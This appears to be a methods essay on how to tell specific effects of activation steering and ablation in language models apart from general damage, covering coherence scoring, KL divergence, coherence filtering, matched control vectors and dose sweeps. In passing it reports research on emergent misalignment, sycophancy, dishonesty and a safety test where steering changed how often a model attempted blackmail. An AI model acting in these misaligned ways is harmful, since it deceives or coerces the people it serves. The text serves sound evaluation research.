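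Average coherence and accuracy fell together, but coherence was a poor guide to whether a particular answer was right, with a correlation of only 0.30 across individual responses. Responses with coherence near 1 were still correct 30–35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, and those with coherence of 5 were correct 70–90% of the time. A behaviour with lower coherence could also have higher accuracy. Steering the model to be humorous gave 32% accuracy with a coherence of 1.4, while steering it to be educational gave 25% accuracy with a coherence of 1.7.

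Some of that correlation may come from the scoring rule. Sprejer and colleagues marked a response wrong if it lacked a valid answer tag, and missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent text. A model that worked out the right option but failed to tag it would still have been marked wrong. The researchers conclude that steering disrupts reasoning as well as writing. That is plausible, but the evidence would be stronger if they had scored missing tags separately from wrong choices. They also tested only the tool's default strength, so the results don't show whether weaker steering would have avoided the damage.

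Izawa and colleagues found almost the opposite. They steered two models towards and away from six personas, and coherence collapsed at strengths where MMLU scores had hardly changed. The loss on MMLU stayed within 0.5% for every persona except one that made the model invent facts. Perplexity showed no clear relationship with coherence. Scores on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, fell modestly, but only at strengths beyond those where the text began to break down.

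A likely reason is that multiple-choice questions require little writing. Steering that gradually degrades a long answer may not change which option the model picks. This fits the contrast with Sprejer and colleagues, whose models had to write out their reasoning first, although the two studies also used different steering methods. Macocco and colleagues similarly criticize MMLU because its format can't reveal changes in how a model writes.

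Herbster and colleagues found a third pattern in Llama-3.3-70B, where coherence stayed high but MMLU accuracy fell. They gave the model a system prompt that told it to be dishonest, then steered it back towards honesty. They chose steering settings that kept coherence to at least 90% of the honest-prompt score of 95 out of 100. One method passed with a coherence of 87 but cut MMLU accuracy from 82% to 66%. A simpler method kept coherence at 89 and lowered MMLU accuracy by about 13 points. MMLU was more sensitive to steering than their other two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which rate the quality of open-ended answers.

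Herbster and colleagues attribute the larger loss here to their method pushing tokens that needed no correction. The method is meant to push only tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary, but in Llama, activations from ordinary exam questions also fell near that boundary or on the dishonest side. The method preserved capabilities better on Qwen3.6-27B.

MMLU scores and coherence can each drop without the other, so an experimenter needs a benchmark that tests skills similar to those the target task requires. If the zinc question calls for a paragraph of chemistry, asking the model for a paragraph on another subject is a better test than a multiple-choice exam.

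### How far the probabilities have moved

The measures so far depend on finished text or finished answers. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the intervention. If p(v) is the original probability of token v and q(v) is the altered one,

D(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) ln[p(v)/q(v)],

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result is in units called nats. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they separate. Researchers usually average it over many prompts, as *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) does. Reversing p and q gives a different number, so a report should state the order.

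KL divergence can detect changes too small to affect the text, but it doesn't measure whether a change matters. Suppose a model can answer only "True" or "False". If an intervention lowers its probability of "True" from 90% to 70%, the divergence is 0.12 nats and the most likely answer is still "True". If it lowers the probability from 60% to 40%, the divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the most likely answer is now "False". A large divergence can also be harmless, for example if the model just starts its answers with a different word.

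Tiwari and colleagues report a mean divergence of 0.11 nats for their ablation and describe it as a localised shift in the model's output, yet about 12% of the answers changed. An average can also conceal a few large shifts. At the extreme, if all of the divergence came from the statements with changed answers, those would average about 0.9 nats each. The percentiles of the divergence would show whether it was concentrated in this way. The figure also appears to come from the True/False task itself, so it includes the intended effect. Off-target KL, the same measure on unrelated prompts, would better estimate collateral damage, and it is also useful for choosing comparison interventions.

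There is no general threshold for damage. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares divergence with benchmark scores as it steers a model of 1.5 billion parameters more and more strongly:

| Steering strength | KL divergence (nats) | Accuracy at recalling facts without a source text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 31.6% |
| 10 | 0.019 | 31–32% |
| 20 | 0.076 | 31–32% |
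| 25 | 0.117 | 31–32% |
| 30 | 0.170 | 29.8% |
| 40 | 0.303 | 28.2% |

The study mentions 0.1 nats as a threshold from earlier work, but recall changed little just above it. MMLU accuracy was 40.0% at strength 20 and 42.3% without steering, a difference of about one standard error. A divergence of 0.11 nats would therefore not be alarming in this model, but it could still be a problem in Gemma, where the task, intervention and prompts were all different.

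The figures also follow a rule given in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). For small pushes, the divergence grows with the square of the strength. Doubling the strength from 10 to 20 quadruples the divergence, as does doubling it again to 40. Halving the strength therefore reduces the divergence by about three quarters, which can make a modest reduction in strength look more protective than it is.

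Most studies measure the divergence at a single token or along the unaltered model's text. When a steered model writes freely, each unusual token becomes part of the context for the next, and small shifts can build up. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that divergence along the original model's text doesn't capture all of this. An answer can therefore start well and end in a loop even when the measured divergence is low, so the experimenter should still read some long outputs.

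### What happens when incoherent answers are dropped

Experimenters have good reasons to drop the answers they have identified as incoherent. Researchers who study emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples, usually have a judge rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They call an answer misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that without the coherence threshold, gibberish might count as harmful.

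The trouble is that an intervention may garble some prompts more than others, so the answers that remain are no longer a fair sample. Suppose an experimenter puts 200 prompts to a model, one answer each, and a behaviour appears in 40 of the answers. Under steering, only 100 answers are coherent, and 10 of those show the behaviour:

| | Coherent, behaviour present | Coherent, behaviour absent | Incoherent | Total |
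|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 160 | 0 | 200 |
| Steered | 10 | 90 | 100 | 200 |

The rate among coherent answers fell from 20% to 10%, but this doesn't show that steering reduced the behaviour, because nobody knows what the model would have done on the 100 prompts where its output broke down. If its output had stayed intact, the rate over all 200 prompts could have been anywhere from 5% (10/200), if it never showed the behaviour on those 100, to 55% (110/200), if it always did. The 20% baseline is well inside this range.

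If k of n answers are coherent and show the behaviour, and m are incoherent, the possible range is from k/n to (k + m)/n. In the example, with 10 positive answers, the top of the range would stay below the baseline only if fewer than 30 answers were incoherent. Sampling error widens the range further.

The bottom of the range, 5%, is the rate at which the steered model produced coherent examples of the behaviour. Someone who cares only about the text that users receive could reasonably report it. A claim about the model's capacities or tendencies requires an estimate of what the model would do without the damage, which this figure doesn't provide.

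Baseline answers to the same prompts can help show whether the behaviour became less common or only appeared to because garbled answers were dropped. Suppose that 30 of the 40 prompts that showed the behaviour at baseline are among the 100 that steering garbled. The other 100 prompts then had a baseline rate of 10%, the same as under steering, so the apparent fall comes entirely from which answers were dropped. If only 20 of the 40 are among the garbled ones, the baseline rate on the remaining prompts was 20%, and the behaviour did become less common on those prompts. Even then, the result covers only the prompts whose answers stayed intact. If answers vary from run to run, sampling several per prompt would make the comparison more reliable.

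A published case shows how wide the range can be. *Position* (2026) collected 150 answers to each of eight prompts from a model trained on a dataset of aesthetic preferences. Of the 1,200 answers, 918 were coherent, and 54 of those were misaligned, a reported rate of 5.9%. The rate over all 1,200 is between 4.5% and 28%, depending on how many of the incoherent answers were misaligned. For a second dataset, the reported rate is 4.5% and the range is 3.9% to 17%. The lower figures are enough to support the experiment's conclusion that training on harmless data can cause some misalignment. But the ranges overlap too much to support a claim that the first dataset causes more misalignment than the second.

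The choice of denominator can even reverse a trend. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) steered a model towards misalignment with increasing strength and measured the share of all answers that were both misaligned and coherent. At the highest strength this share fell, which could look like an improvement, but it fell only because few answers were still coherent. All of those were misaligned, so dividing by coherent answers alone would have given 100%, based on very little data. The earlier insecure-code steering experiment had the same problem at strength 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent. Its harmful rate of zero has a possible range of 0% to 99%.

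Evaluators also have to decide how to count refusals. If a model refuses 60 of 100 requests, answers 30 safely and answers 10 harmfully, its harmful rate is 10% with refusals in the denominator and 25% without them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) keeps refusals where refusing is the desired behaviour, excludes them where the test needs an answer to compare with a reference, and reports the refusal rate separately in both cases. Answers can also be left out of the results because the judge gives no numerical score. Bas and Novak treat refusals by the judge as missing scores, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) drops rows without a numerical alignment score. These omissions might be harmless if they are rare, but they could bias the results if the judge tends to refuse the worst outputs.

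The coherence threshold is partly arbitrary, so trying more than one is worthwhile. *Conditional misalignment* normally excludes answers with scores of 50 or below, but raises the threshold to 99 in one set of tests to keep only clearly coherent answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* checks whether its ranking of models changes with thresholds of 30, 50 and 70. A conclusion that holds at only one threshold depends heavily on how the judge rates borderline answers.

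The simplest remedy is to publish the joint counts, as in the table above, for every condition and strength. Each answer should fall into exactly one group: coherent with the behaviour, coherent without it, refused, incoherent or unscored. Readers can then calculate any of these rates and ranges. The same applies to studies that filter for coherence before asking whether a model can report on its own altered activations. For the zinc experiment, the groups would be right, wrong but coherent, refused, incoherent and unscored. If nearly all of the failures are incoherent, the experiment has measured damage and provides little evidence about chemistry. If most are coherent but wrong, and the model still does well on other questions that need answers of the same length, a specific loss becomes more plausible.

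## Choosing controls that disturb the model equally

Suppose the steered model now writes clearly, but its accuracy on chemistry questions like the zinc one has fallen from 80% to 45%. The vector may have affected something specific to chemistry. But chemistry questions may also be unusually easy to disrupt, or adding any vector of that strength might have lowered the score.

The experimenter needs a control task, such as history questions under the same vector, to check whether chemistry is unusually fragile. They also need a control intervention, such as a different vector on the same chemistry questions, to check whether any intervention would have had the same effect. Either control can mislead if it is poorly matched, because easy history questions may be answered correctly under almost any intervention, and a weak vector may not lower scores on any task.

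### Matching the tasks

Psychologists who study schizophrenia have a similar problem. Patients do worse than healthy people on almost every task, so a low score on one task is weak evidence of a specific impairment. *Windows to the soul* calls this the generalized deficit confound.

A control task should start from about the same accuracy as the target task, because the same damage lowers accuracy by more points in the middle of the scale than near the top. Suppose a model answers 60% of chemistry questions and 99% of capital-city questions correctly, and an intervention lowers the log-odds of a right answer by 1 on every question. Its accuracy falls to 36% on chemistry but only to 97% on capital cities. This uniform damage would look like a selective loss of chemistry.

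A very easy control task can also cause the opposite error. According to *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, healthy adults read single words so quickly and consistently that a slight slowing is enough to classify a patient as impaired. Their scores on face and object recognition vary more, so a patient has to do much worse to stand out. An experimenter who measures a model's drop in performance in standard deviations could make the same error.

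The answers should also be about equally long. If each token has a 1% chance of ruining the answer, 82% of 20-token answers will be unaffected, but only 13% of 200-token answers will. The format matters too, partly because guessing raises scores on multiple-choice tests. A model that falls from 80% accuracy to guessing loses 55 points on a four-option test and nearly 80 on open questions.

Task format may have mattered in Raj's steering experiments. He chose steering strengths that were meant to lower accuracy by at most 3 percentage points on any of three multiple-choice benchmarks. At those strengths, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems with written solutions, fell by 10.2 points on average, although the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions. Someone who used the multiple-choice benchmarks as control tasks might have concluded that steering had specifically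 removed mathematical ability, but the fall could equally have come from having to write out a solution. The comparison was also biased because Raj had chosen the strengths to limit losses on those same three benchmarks.

An intervention's effect can depend even on how the answers are labeled. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with random vectors of the same length. The steering vectors' average advantage was 4.94 standardized units with the original answer labels and zero with the labels reversed. A control task with different labels could therefore show no effect because of its labels rather than its subject.

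Researchers can also match the wording. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) built comparison sentences for a study of grammar by replacing a word with another of similar length and frequency. The two words could differ by up to three characters in length and one unit on a logarithmic frequency scale, which still allows a tenfold difference in frequency. No control task matches the target perfectly, so it is safer to use several that differ from it in different ways.

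### Double dissociation

Even a well-matched control task may be less sensitive to damage than the target. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* raises this concern about experiments that disrupt a brain area with magnetic pulses and find that one task suffers more than another. Neuropsychologists call that pattern a single dissociation. They put more trust in a double dissociation, which needs a second intervention with the opposite effect. In this invented example, both tasks start at 80%:

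| | Chemistry | History |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 80% | 80% |
| Ablation A | 45% | 76% |
| Ablation B | 77% | 50% |

Chemistry being the more fragile task could explain the results of ablation A alone, but not those of A and B together. Suppose that both ablations only cause general damage, and that more damage always lowers the score on each task, though perhaps at different rates. Chemistry scores are lower under A than under B, so A must be the more damaging ablation. History scores should then also be lower under A, but they are 26 points higher. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves more generally that two measures cannot show a double dissociation if each depends monotonically on a single common source.

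*Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the classic case from brain lesions, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. The models' average accuracy was between 81% and 85% in every domain. For each task, the researchers estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most. They then overwrote those neurons' activations with values from an alternative version of the problem and tested the model on the other tasks.

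Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the other task came from the same domain and by 2.5% when it came from a different one. Because every ablation covered the same share of neurons, each also served as a size-matched control for the rest. The selectivity varied a lot:

| Neurons ablated | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
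| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The two sets of ablations also led to different kinds of mistakes. After the language ablations, the models made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly, whereas after the physical-reasoning ablations they wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. Broad damage would probably have affected both grammar and reasoning, so this difference is evidence against it.

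Critics object that researchers infer too much from double dissociations. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that they can arise in distributed networks without separate modules. This objection matters for Han and colleagues' claim that models have a modular architecture, but much less for the zinc experiment, where the experimenter only needs to know whether the ablation hurt chemistry in particular, not whether the model has a chemistry module.

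### Why equal length is not equal disturbance

The usual control for a steering vector is a random vector of the same length. This is easy to make, but vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, depending on their direction.

The size of a lesion is also a poor guide to how much it disturbs the model. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), removing one part of the attention mechanism from the early layers of a small Gemma model cut its responses to about a tenth of their normal length, while random lesions of the same size left the length unchanged. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), however, size-matched random lesions did lower scores on a language test, and larger ones lowered them further.

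Luo and colleagues give a formula relating the size of a steering push to the KL divergence it causes, which shows how pushes of equal length can disturb the model unequally. Let pᵧ be the model's probability for token y, and let the activations be pushed a distance c along a unit vector v. Let rᵧ and r′ᵧ be the first and second derivatives of ln pᵧ with respect to c, both at c = 0. The derivation takes five steps.

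1. For a small push, ln pᵧ changes by about c·rᵧ + ½c²·r′ᵧ. The divergence is minus the average of this change, weighted by the original probabilities: D ≈ −c Σ pᵧrᵧ − ½c² Σ pᵧr′ᵧ.
2. The probabilities always add up to 1, so any gains and losses cancel and Σ pᵧrᵧ = 0. The term in c disappears.
3. That sum stays at zero as c grows, so its own rate of change is also zero. This gives Σ pᵧr′ᵧ = −Σ pᵧrᵧ², and therefore D ≈ ½c² Σ pᵧrᵧ².
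4. Averaging over a set of unrelated prompts gives the off-target KL, κ ≈ ½c²S(v). Here S(v) is the average of Σ pᵧrᵧ² and measures how sensitive the model is to a push along v. In matrix notation it is vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher information.
5. A behaviour score changes by about c·g(v), where g(v) is its rate of change along v. Solving step 4 for c and substituting gives Δs ≈ √(2κ) · g(v)/√S(v).

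Matching the vectors' lengths fixes c but lets S(v) vary. If S is 4 for a steering vector and 0.04 for a random one, then at c = 0.2 the steering vector causes a divergence of 0.08 nats and the random vector only 0.0008. The random vector would have to be ten times as long to disturb the model equally. Step 5 shows that if the experimenter matches κ instead, the effect depends only on how much the behaviour changes for a given disturbance, which is what the comparison is supposed to measure.

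Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) makes the same argument for controls in tests of whether models can report changes to their own activations. A random direction tends to miss the directions that carry meaningful features, so it does less damage than a real intervention of the same length and makes the real one look more distinctive. Matching the damage is harder in practice. Ferrara matched it for one of eight models, overshot in a second, and used fixed-length vectors for the other six.

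A poor choice of random direction has already produced one misleading anomaly. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly, and researchers found that these errors changed GPT-2's output much more than random errors of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replaced the random errors with differences between two artificial activations that had the same mean and covariance as real ones. These differences changed the output more than ordinary random directions did, and most of the anomaly disappeared, although the result varied by layer.

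They also found a fault in an earlier control, which pushed each activation towards a randomly generated one. This partly subtracted the original activation, so it disturbed the model more than a fair control would have.

KL matching has limits too. The formula is only an approximation for small pushes, so Luo and colleagues searched for the right strength of each vector by measuring the divergence directly. The match also holds only for the chosen prompts, so two vectors that disturb unrelated text equally can still disturb chemistry questions by very different amounts.

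### Which directions to compare with

KL matching settles how strong a control vector should be, but the experimenter must still choose where it points. Luo and colleagues compare a steering vector with three families of directions:

- **Isotropic random directions** are equally likely to point anywhere. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the steering vector.
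- **Directions in the main activation subspace** are random combinations of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. They test whether the steering vector does more than push the model along its most common lines of variation.
- **Sign-randomized directions** come from the same example pairs as the steering vector. For each pair, a coin flip decides whether to subtract the second example from the first or the first from the second. This preserves the material and the method but scrambles the labels. Raj calls his version label-shuffled.

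Another option is a vector for an unrelated concept. Such a vector may still affect the behavior being tested. In one safety test, vectors from unrelated contrasts changed how often a model attempted blackmail.

Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to go along with users' mistakes. They made 320 control directions in each of three families and adjusted the strength of each one until its off-target KL was between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. They used only unrelated prompts to set the strengths, so they could not tune a control to produce a convenient result. The steering vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by an average of 4.23 logits (the model's raw scores).

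| Control family | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that matched or beat steering | Controls with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main activation subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The cosine in the last column measures alignment with the steering vector, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. With only isotropic controls, the steering vector would have looked highly specific. Even those controls produced 26.5% of its effect on average, so part of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model.

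The average effect passed against the first two families of controls, but the sign-randomized comparison gave a p-value of 1.6%, above the 1% limit that the researchers had set in advance. All four controls that beat the steering vector were nearly copies of it, having cosines above 0.80 with it.

This happens because coin flips do not reliably remove what the pairs have in common. Imagine that every pair gives exactly the same difference, d. However the coins land, the average is then some multiple of d, unless heads and tails tie exactly. Rescaled to the chosen strength, it becomes either the steering vector or its reverse. Real pairs differ from one another, so the overlap is smaller. Luo and colleagues show that the typical cosine is roughly

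A = (root-mean-square of each difference's component along the steering vector) / (root-mean-square length of the differences).

For their vector, A was 0.61 and the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more pairs does not solve the problem. An experimenter can calculate A and the cosines from stored activations without running the model again.

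Controls only partly aligned with the steering vector produced most of its effect. Of the 960 controls, those with cosines around 0.3 produced 73% of the effect, and those around 0.7 produced 91%. Direction does matter, since the exact reverse of the steering vector moved the preference by −3.90. But many directions work nearly as well as the chosen one, so this vector is not the model's unique representation of the behaviour.

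### How to read a failed comparison

The steering vector also failed a stricter test, based on the questions where it worked worst, against all three families of controls. Luo and colleagues sorted the vector's effects on 128 questions and compared the seventh-lowest, −1.50, with the same figure for the controls. They describe the overall result as a failure to establish specificity and explicitly decline to treat it as evidence that the effect is absent.

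That caution seems right, because they don't know how often the worst-case test would detect a real effect. The test of the average also has limited sensitivity. They built artificial directions with known alignment to the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest, then checked which ones stood out from all three control families. Directions with an alignment of 0.20 stood out, but those with 0.15 did not. The steering vector's alignment was 0.154. This check used fewer controls and a different threshold, but it suggests that the test could miss vectors about as well aligned as the one under study.

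A vector can pass the complete procedure. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues used vectors that push a model to continue English text in French, an effect that is easy to verify. These positive controls passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. All three passes disappeared when the researchers slightly relaxed the assumption behind the sign flips, so they are less secure than they appear.

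The assumption is that, if the intended concept had no effect, each pair's labels could just as well have been swapped. The pairs for the anti-sycophancy vector make this doubtful. The desired answer always began with "No" and the undesired one with "Yes", so the vector may partly encode a tendency to say no. Sign randomization cannot separate this tendency from the intended concept, because each coin flip reverses both.

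A control task can distinguish a steering vector that makes a model answer correctly from one that makes it contradict the user. Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They tested two models with two scoring methods. In all four combinations, the vector raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong, and someone might report that as successful steering. But in three of the four, it also lowered that score when the user was right. The vector had apparently made the models contradict people. A control using random directions would not have revealed this.

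The verdict also depended on how the models answered. When people rated free-text replies, DeepSeek gave mistaken users the correct fact 17 percentage points more often and did no worse with users who were right. Qwen improved by less than 2 points.

### When all the controls stay near zero

Raj reports a much cleaner result. He built steering vectors for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then chose strengths that lowered benchmark accuracy by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. This produced 109 distinct settings, each a combination of vector, layer and strength. On new questions, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144).

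At each setting, Raj also tried 20 vectors from each of three control families: random vectors of the same length, label-shuffled vectors of the same length, and random vectors with the same off-target KL. The average effect for each family stayed within 0.014 of zero in every model.

One reason these averages look so different from Luo and colleagues' results is that the effects of the shuffled vectors cancel out. In the example with identical pairs, half of the shuffled vectors would reproduce the full steering effect and half would reverse it, giving an average of zero. An average near zero therefore doesn't show that individual controls have little effect. In Raj's other comparison, which is more informative, steering beat the 97.5th percentile of the label-shuffled controls at only 72.5% of settings, and at only 53% in Llama 3.1. The figure was about 96% for random vectors of equal length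 and about 84% with KL matching.

Averaging over settings can also hide a drift in one direction. Raj steered each behaviour both up and down and counted movement in the intended direction as a gain. If any disturbance made a model more sycophantic, for example, random vectors would appear to help when the aim was more sycophancy and to hurt when the aim was less, and these effects would tend to cancel in the average. Reporting results for each aim separately would show whether this happened.

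Raj's free-text results contain a possible case of such drift. A judge rated hallucination on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 under steering in either direction. Because opposite directions both raised the score, the effect looks more like general disturbance than control of hallucination. Sycophancy steering worked as intended, with an average score of 1.35 under negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering.

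Raj's main finding that the learned vectors work better than random ones on average still holds, but this does limit what the controls show at a single setting. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so Raj treats the percentiles as descriptive. Luo and colleagues similarly abandoned a first run with 100 controls per family because its smallest possible p-value, after correction for three comparisons, was 3/101, or about 3%, which is above their 1% limit.

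His KL-matched controls have the right strength, but because they are isotropic, they are nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. His label-shuffled controls match it only in length. Luo and colleagues matched all of their families on KL, which is the harder comparison.

### Removing a direction that should not matter

Ablations need controls too. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* studies models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. It looks for a direction that separates the cases where the model gave in from those where it kept its answer. It scores each direction by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, and counts any score below 0.70 as a failure.

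In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction scored 0.778. Removing it cut the rate at which the model switched to a wrong answer from 17.8% to 13.0%. As a negative control, the study removed a direction that had failed, with a score of 0.632, from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The changes in percentage points were:

| Model | Direction's score | Change in switching rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
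| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (barely passed) | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

The study concludes from the negative control that the ablation doesn't just perturb the model in a general way. But the control comes from a different and much smaller model, so it is weak evidence of how Qwen2.5-7B would respond to losing an irrelevant direction. Removing a failed or random direction from the 7B model itself, matched on off-target KL, would have been a better test.

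The control is also imprecise, with an interval that includes −4.8 points, the effect it is supposed to lack. The two effects differ by 2.7 points, with a rough 95% interval from −3 to 8, so the data don't clearly separate them. The control looks a little better in relative terms. The 7B model's switching rate fell by 27%. The same relative fall from the smaller model's baseline of 24.0% would have been about 6.5 points, just outside the control's interval.

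The study calls its Llama-3.1-8B result a null, not merely underpowered, because the interval excludes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. By the same standard, the negative control is underpowered, at least in percentage points. A different weakness of the Llama result is that 13% of the model's outputs fell into repetition both with and without the ablation.

### Combining the controls

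The controls answer different questions, so passing one cannot make up for omitting another.

| Control | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched task | The intervention hurts the target task more than a similar one | The target may be more fragile |
| Double dissociation | A single scale of general damage cannot explain both losses | Whether the model has separate modules |
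| Random direction, equal length | The chosen direction has more effect than an arbitrary one of the same size | The random direction may disturb the model less |
| Random direction, equal off-target KL | The effect exceeds that of an equal general disturbance | Many other directions may work as well |
| Main activation subspace, equal KL | The effect exceeds that of pushing along the model's common lines of variation | Some controls may overlap with the target |
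| Sign-randomized direction, equal KL | The consistent labelling of the pairs matters | Controls may resemble the target, and anything that always accompanies the label remains |
| Reversed vector | The effect depends on the sign of the push | The vector may carry a different concept |
| Failed direction, same model | Removing just any direction does not produce the effect | A small sample may miss a real effect |

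Control tasks and control interventions work best together. When neurologists compare a patient's scores on two tasks, they can check whether the gap is larger than those found among healthy people. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* applies this criterion to language and arithmetic. The zinc experimenter can do the same with control vectors in place of healthy people. Suppose the steering vector leaves the model's chemistry score 31 points below its history score. The experimenter runs both tests under each of several hundred KL-matched control vectors and records the gaps. If gaps of 30 points are common, chemistry is probably just easier to disrupt. If the largest gap is 9 points, neither chemistry's fragility nor the general disturbance explains the loss well.

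## Varying the strength of the intervention

Even a well-controlled comparison can mislead if it tests only one strength. Cao and colleagues found almost no coherent harmful answers at strengths 1 and 5 but many in between. Strength 1 barely changed the model, and strength 5 broke it, so a test at either strength alone would have missed most of the harmful answers.

Testing at only one strength can also reverse a comparison. Researchers often choose a steering strength in ordinary chat and then use it in an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps with tools. They summarise the change as the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured the effect at many strengths in both settings. In all five combinations of model and steering goal in the main analysis, this ratio was above 1 at one strength and below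 1 at another. For OLMo-2-7B it ranged from 3.9 to 0.59, so a researcher who tested one strength could have reported that steering had almost four times as much effect in the agent as in chat, or little more than half as much.

### Choosing a dose scale

The simplest scale is the number that multiplies the steering vector, but the same number has different effects in different models. In chat, steering reached half its full effect at 4.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and at about 2,320 in Gemma-3-12B. Much of this 479-fold spread comes from differences in the size of the models' activations. When Pinto divided each figure by the typical length of that model's activations, the spread across six combinations fell to about 22-fold.

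*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the intervention to the activation's length. It replaces an activation h with h + α‖h‖v, where α is the strength, ‖h‖ is the activation's length, and v is a vector of length 1. A strength of 0.1 therefore adds a vector one tenth as long as the activation. The study tests strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Interventions of the same relative size can do different amounts of damage. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a Qwen agent with several vectors. Under a push towards using tools, 12.8 times the residual stream's root-mean-square size, the agent still made tool calls in 74% of scenarios. A push towards deference stopped tool calls completely, though it was only 10.2 times the root-mean-square size. Yap attributes the difference to the vectors'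 directions, but they also acted at different layers.

Off-target KL is usually a better scale for dose when comparing vectors, for the same reason that it is better for matching controls. Luo and colleagues measure it over 16 tokens on neutral prompts. For weak interventions, its square root grows roughly in proportion to strength, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses this to estimate effects between measured strengths. If an effect is 2 at a KL of 0.04 and 4 at 0.16, the estimate at 0.09 is 3, because the square root of 0.09 (0.3) is halfway between those of 0.04 (0.2) and 0.16 (0.4).

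A natural measure of strength for weight noise is the noise's standard deviation as a fraction of the typical weight magnitude in the same layer. For quantization, it is the number of bits, but each bit removed roughly doubles the gap between neighbouring values that the format can store, so removing one bit may take a model from nearly intact to broken. Off-target KL can be used to compare noise, quantization and steering on a common scale, though interventions with equal KL don't necessarily damage the same abilities.

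The steps between strengths must be small enough to show where the curves bend. Pinto requires at least five strengths, with the largest at least four times the smallest and the half-effect point between them. Only one of 25 pairs of sweeps from earlier work met this rule. A practical approach is to start with a wide range and add strengths where a score changes quickly.

### Reading the curves

The experimenter can then plot the target score, a matched control score and coherence against the dose. Five shapes are especially useful to recognise:

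| Shape | Explanations that survive | What could mimic it |
|---|---|---|
| Target falls first | The ability is selectively removed, or present but unexpressed | The target task is more fragile or needs longer answers |
| All three fall together | Broad damage | The edit breaks one skill or answer format that both tasks need |
| Target rises, then falls | The edit disrupted something that suppressed the ability, then caused damage | The vector favours the words of the right answer, or the peak is chance |
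| All three stay flat | The edit is inert or too weak | The edit misses the layer or tokens that matter, or the target score was already at its floor |
| Sudden cliff | The model switched behaviour, or its output collapsed | The steps are too wide, or the scoring rule has a sharp threshold |

When all three fall together, a dose between two of those tested may still have a selective effect. Smaller steps would show whether the target starts to fall before the others.

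People looking for hidden abilities hope to see scores rise and then fall as the intervention gets stronger, because the rise could mean that the intervention disrupted whatever was holding an ability back. Adding noise to the weights can also raise scores for this reason. But a vector for a behaviour produces the same pattern when the score measures that behaviour. At strength 2, Yap's autonomy vector cut requests for the user's help from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.3 to 2.1. Above strength 5, the agent made no tool calls. The agent could already act alone, so the rise reflects a change in how inclined it was to do so.

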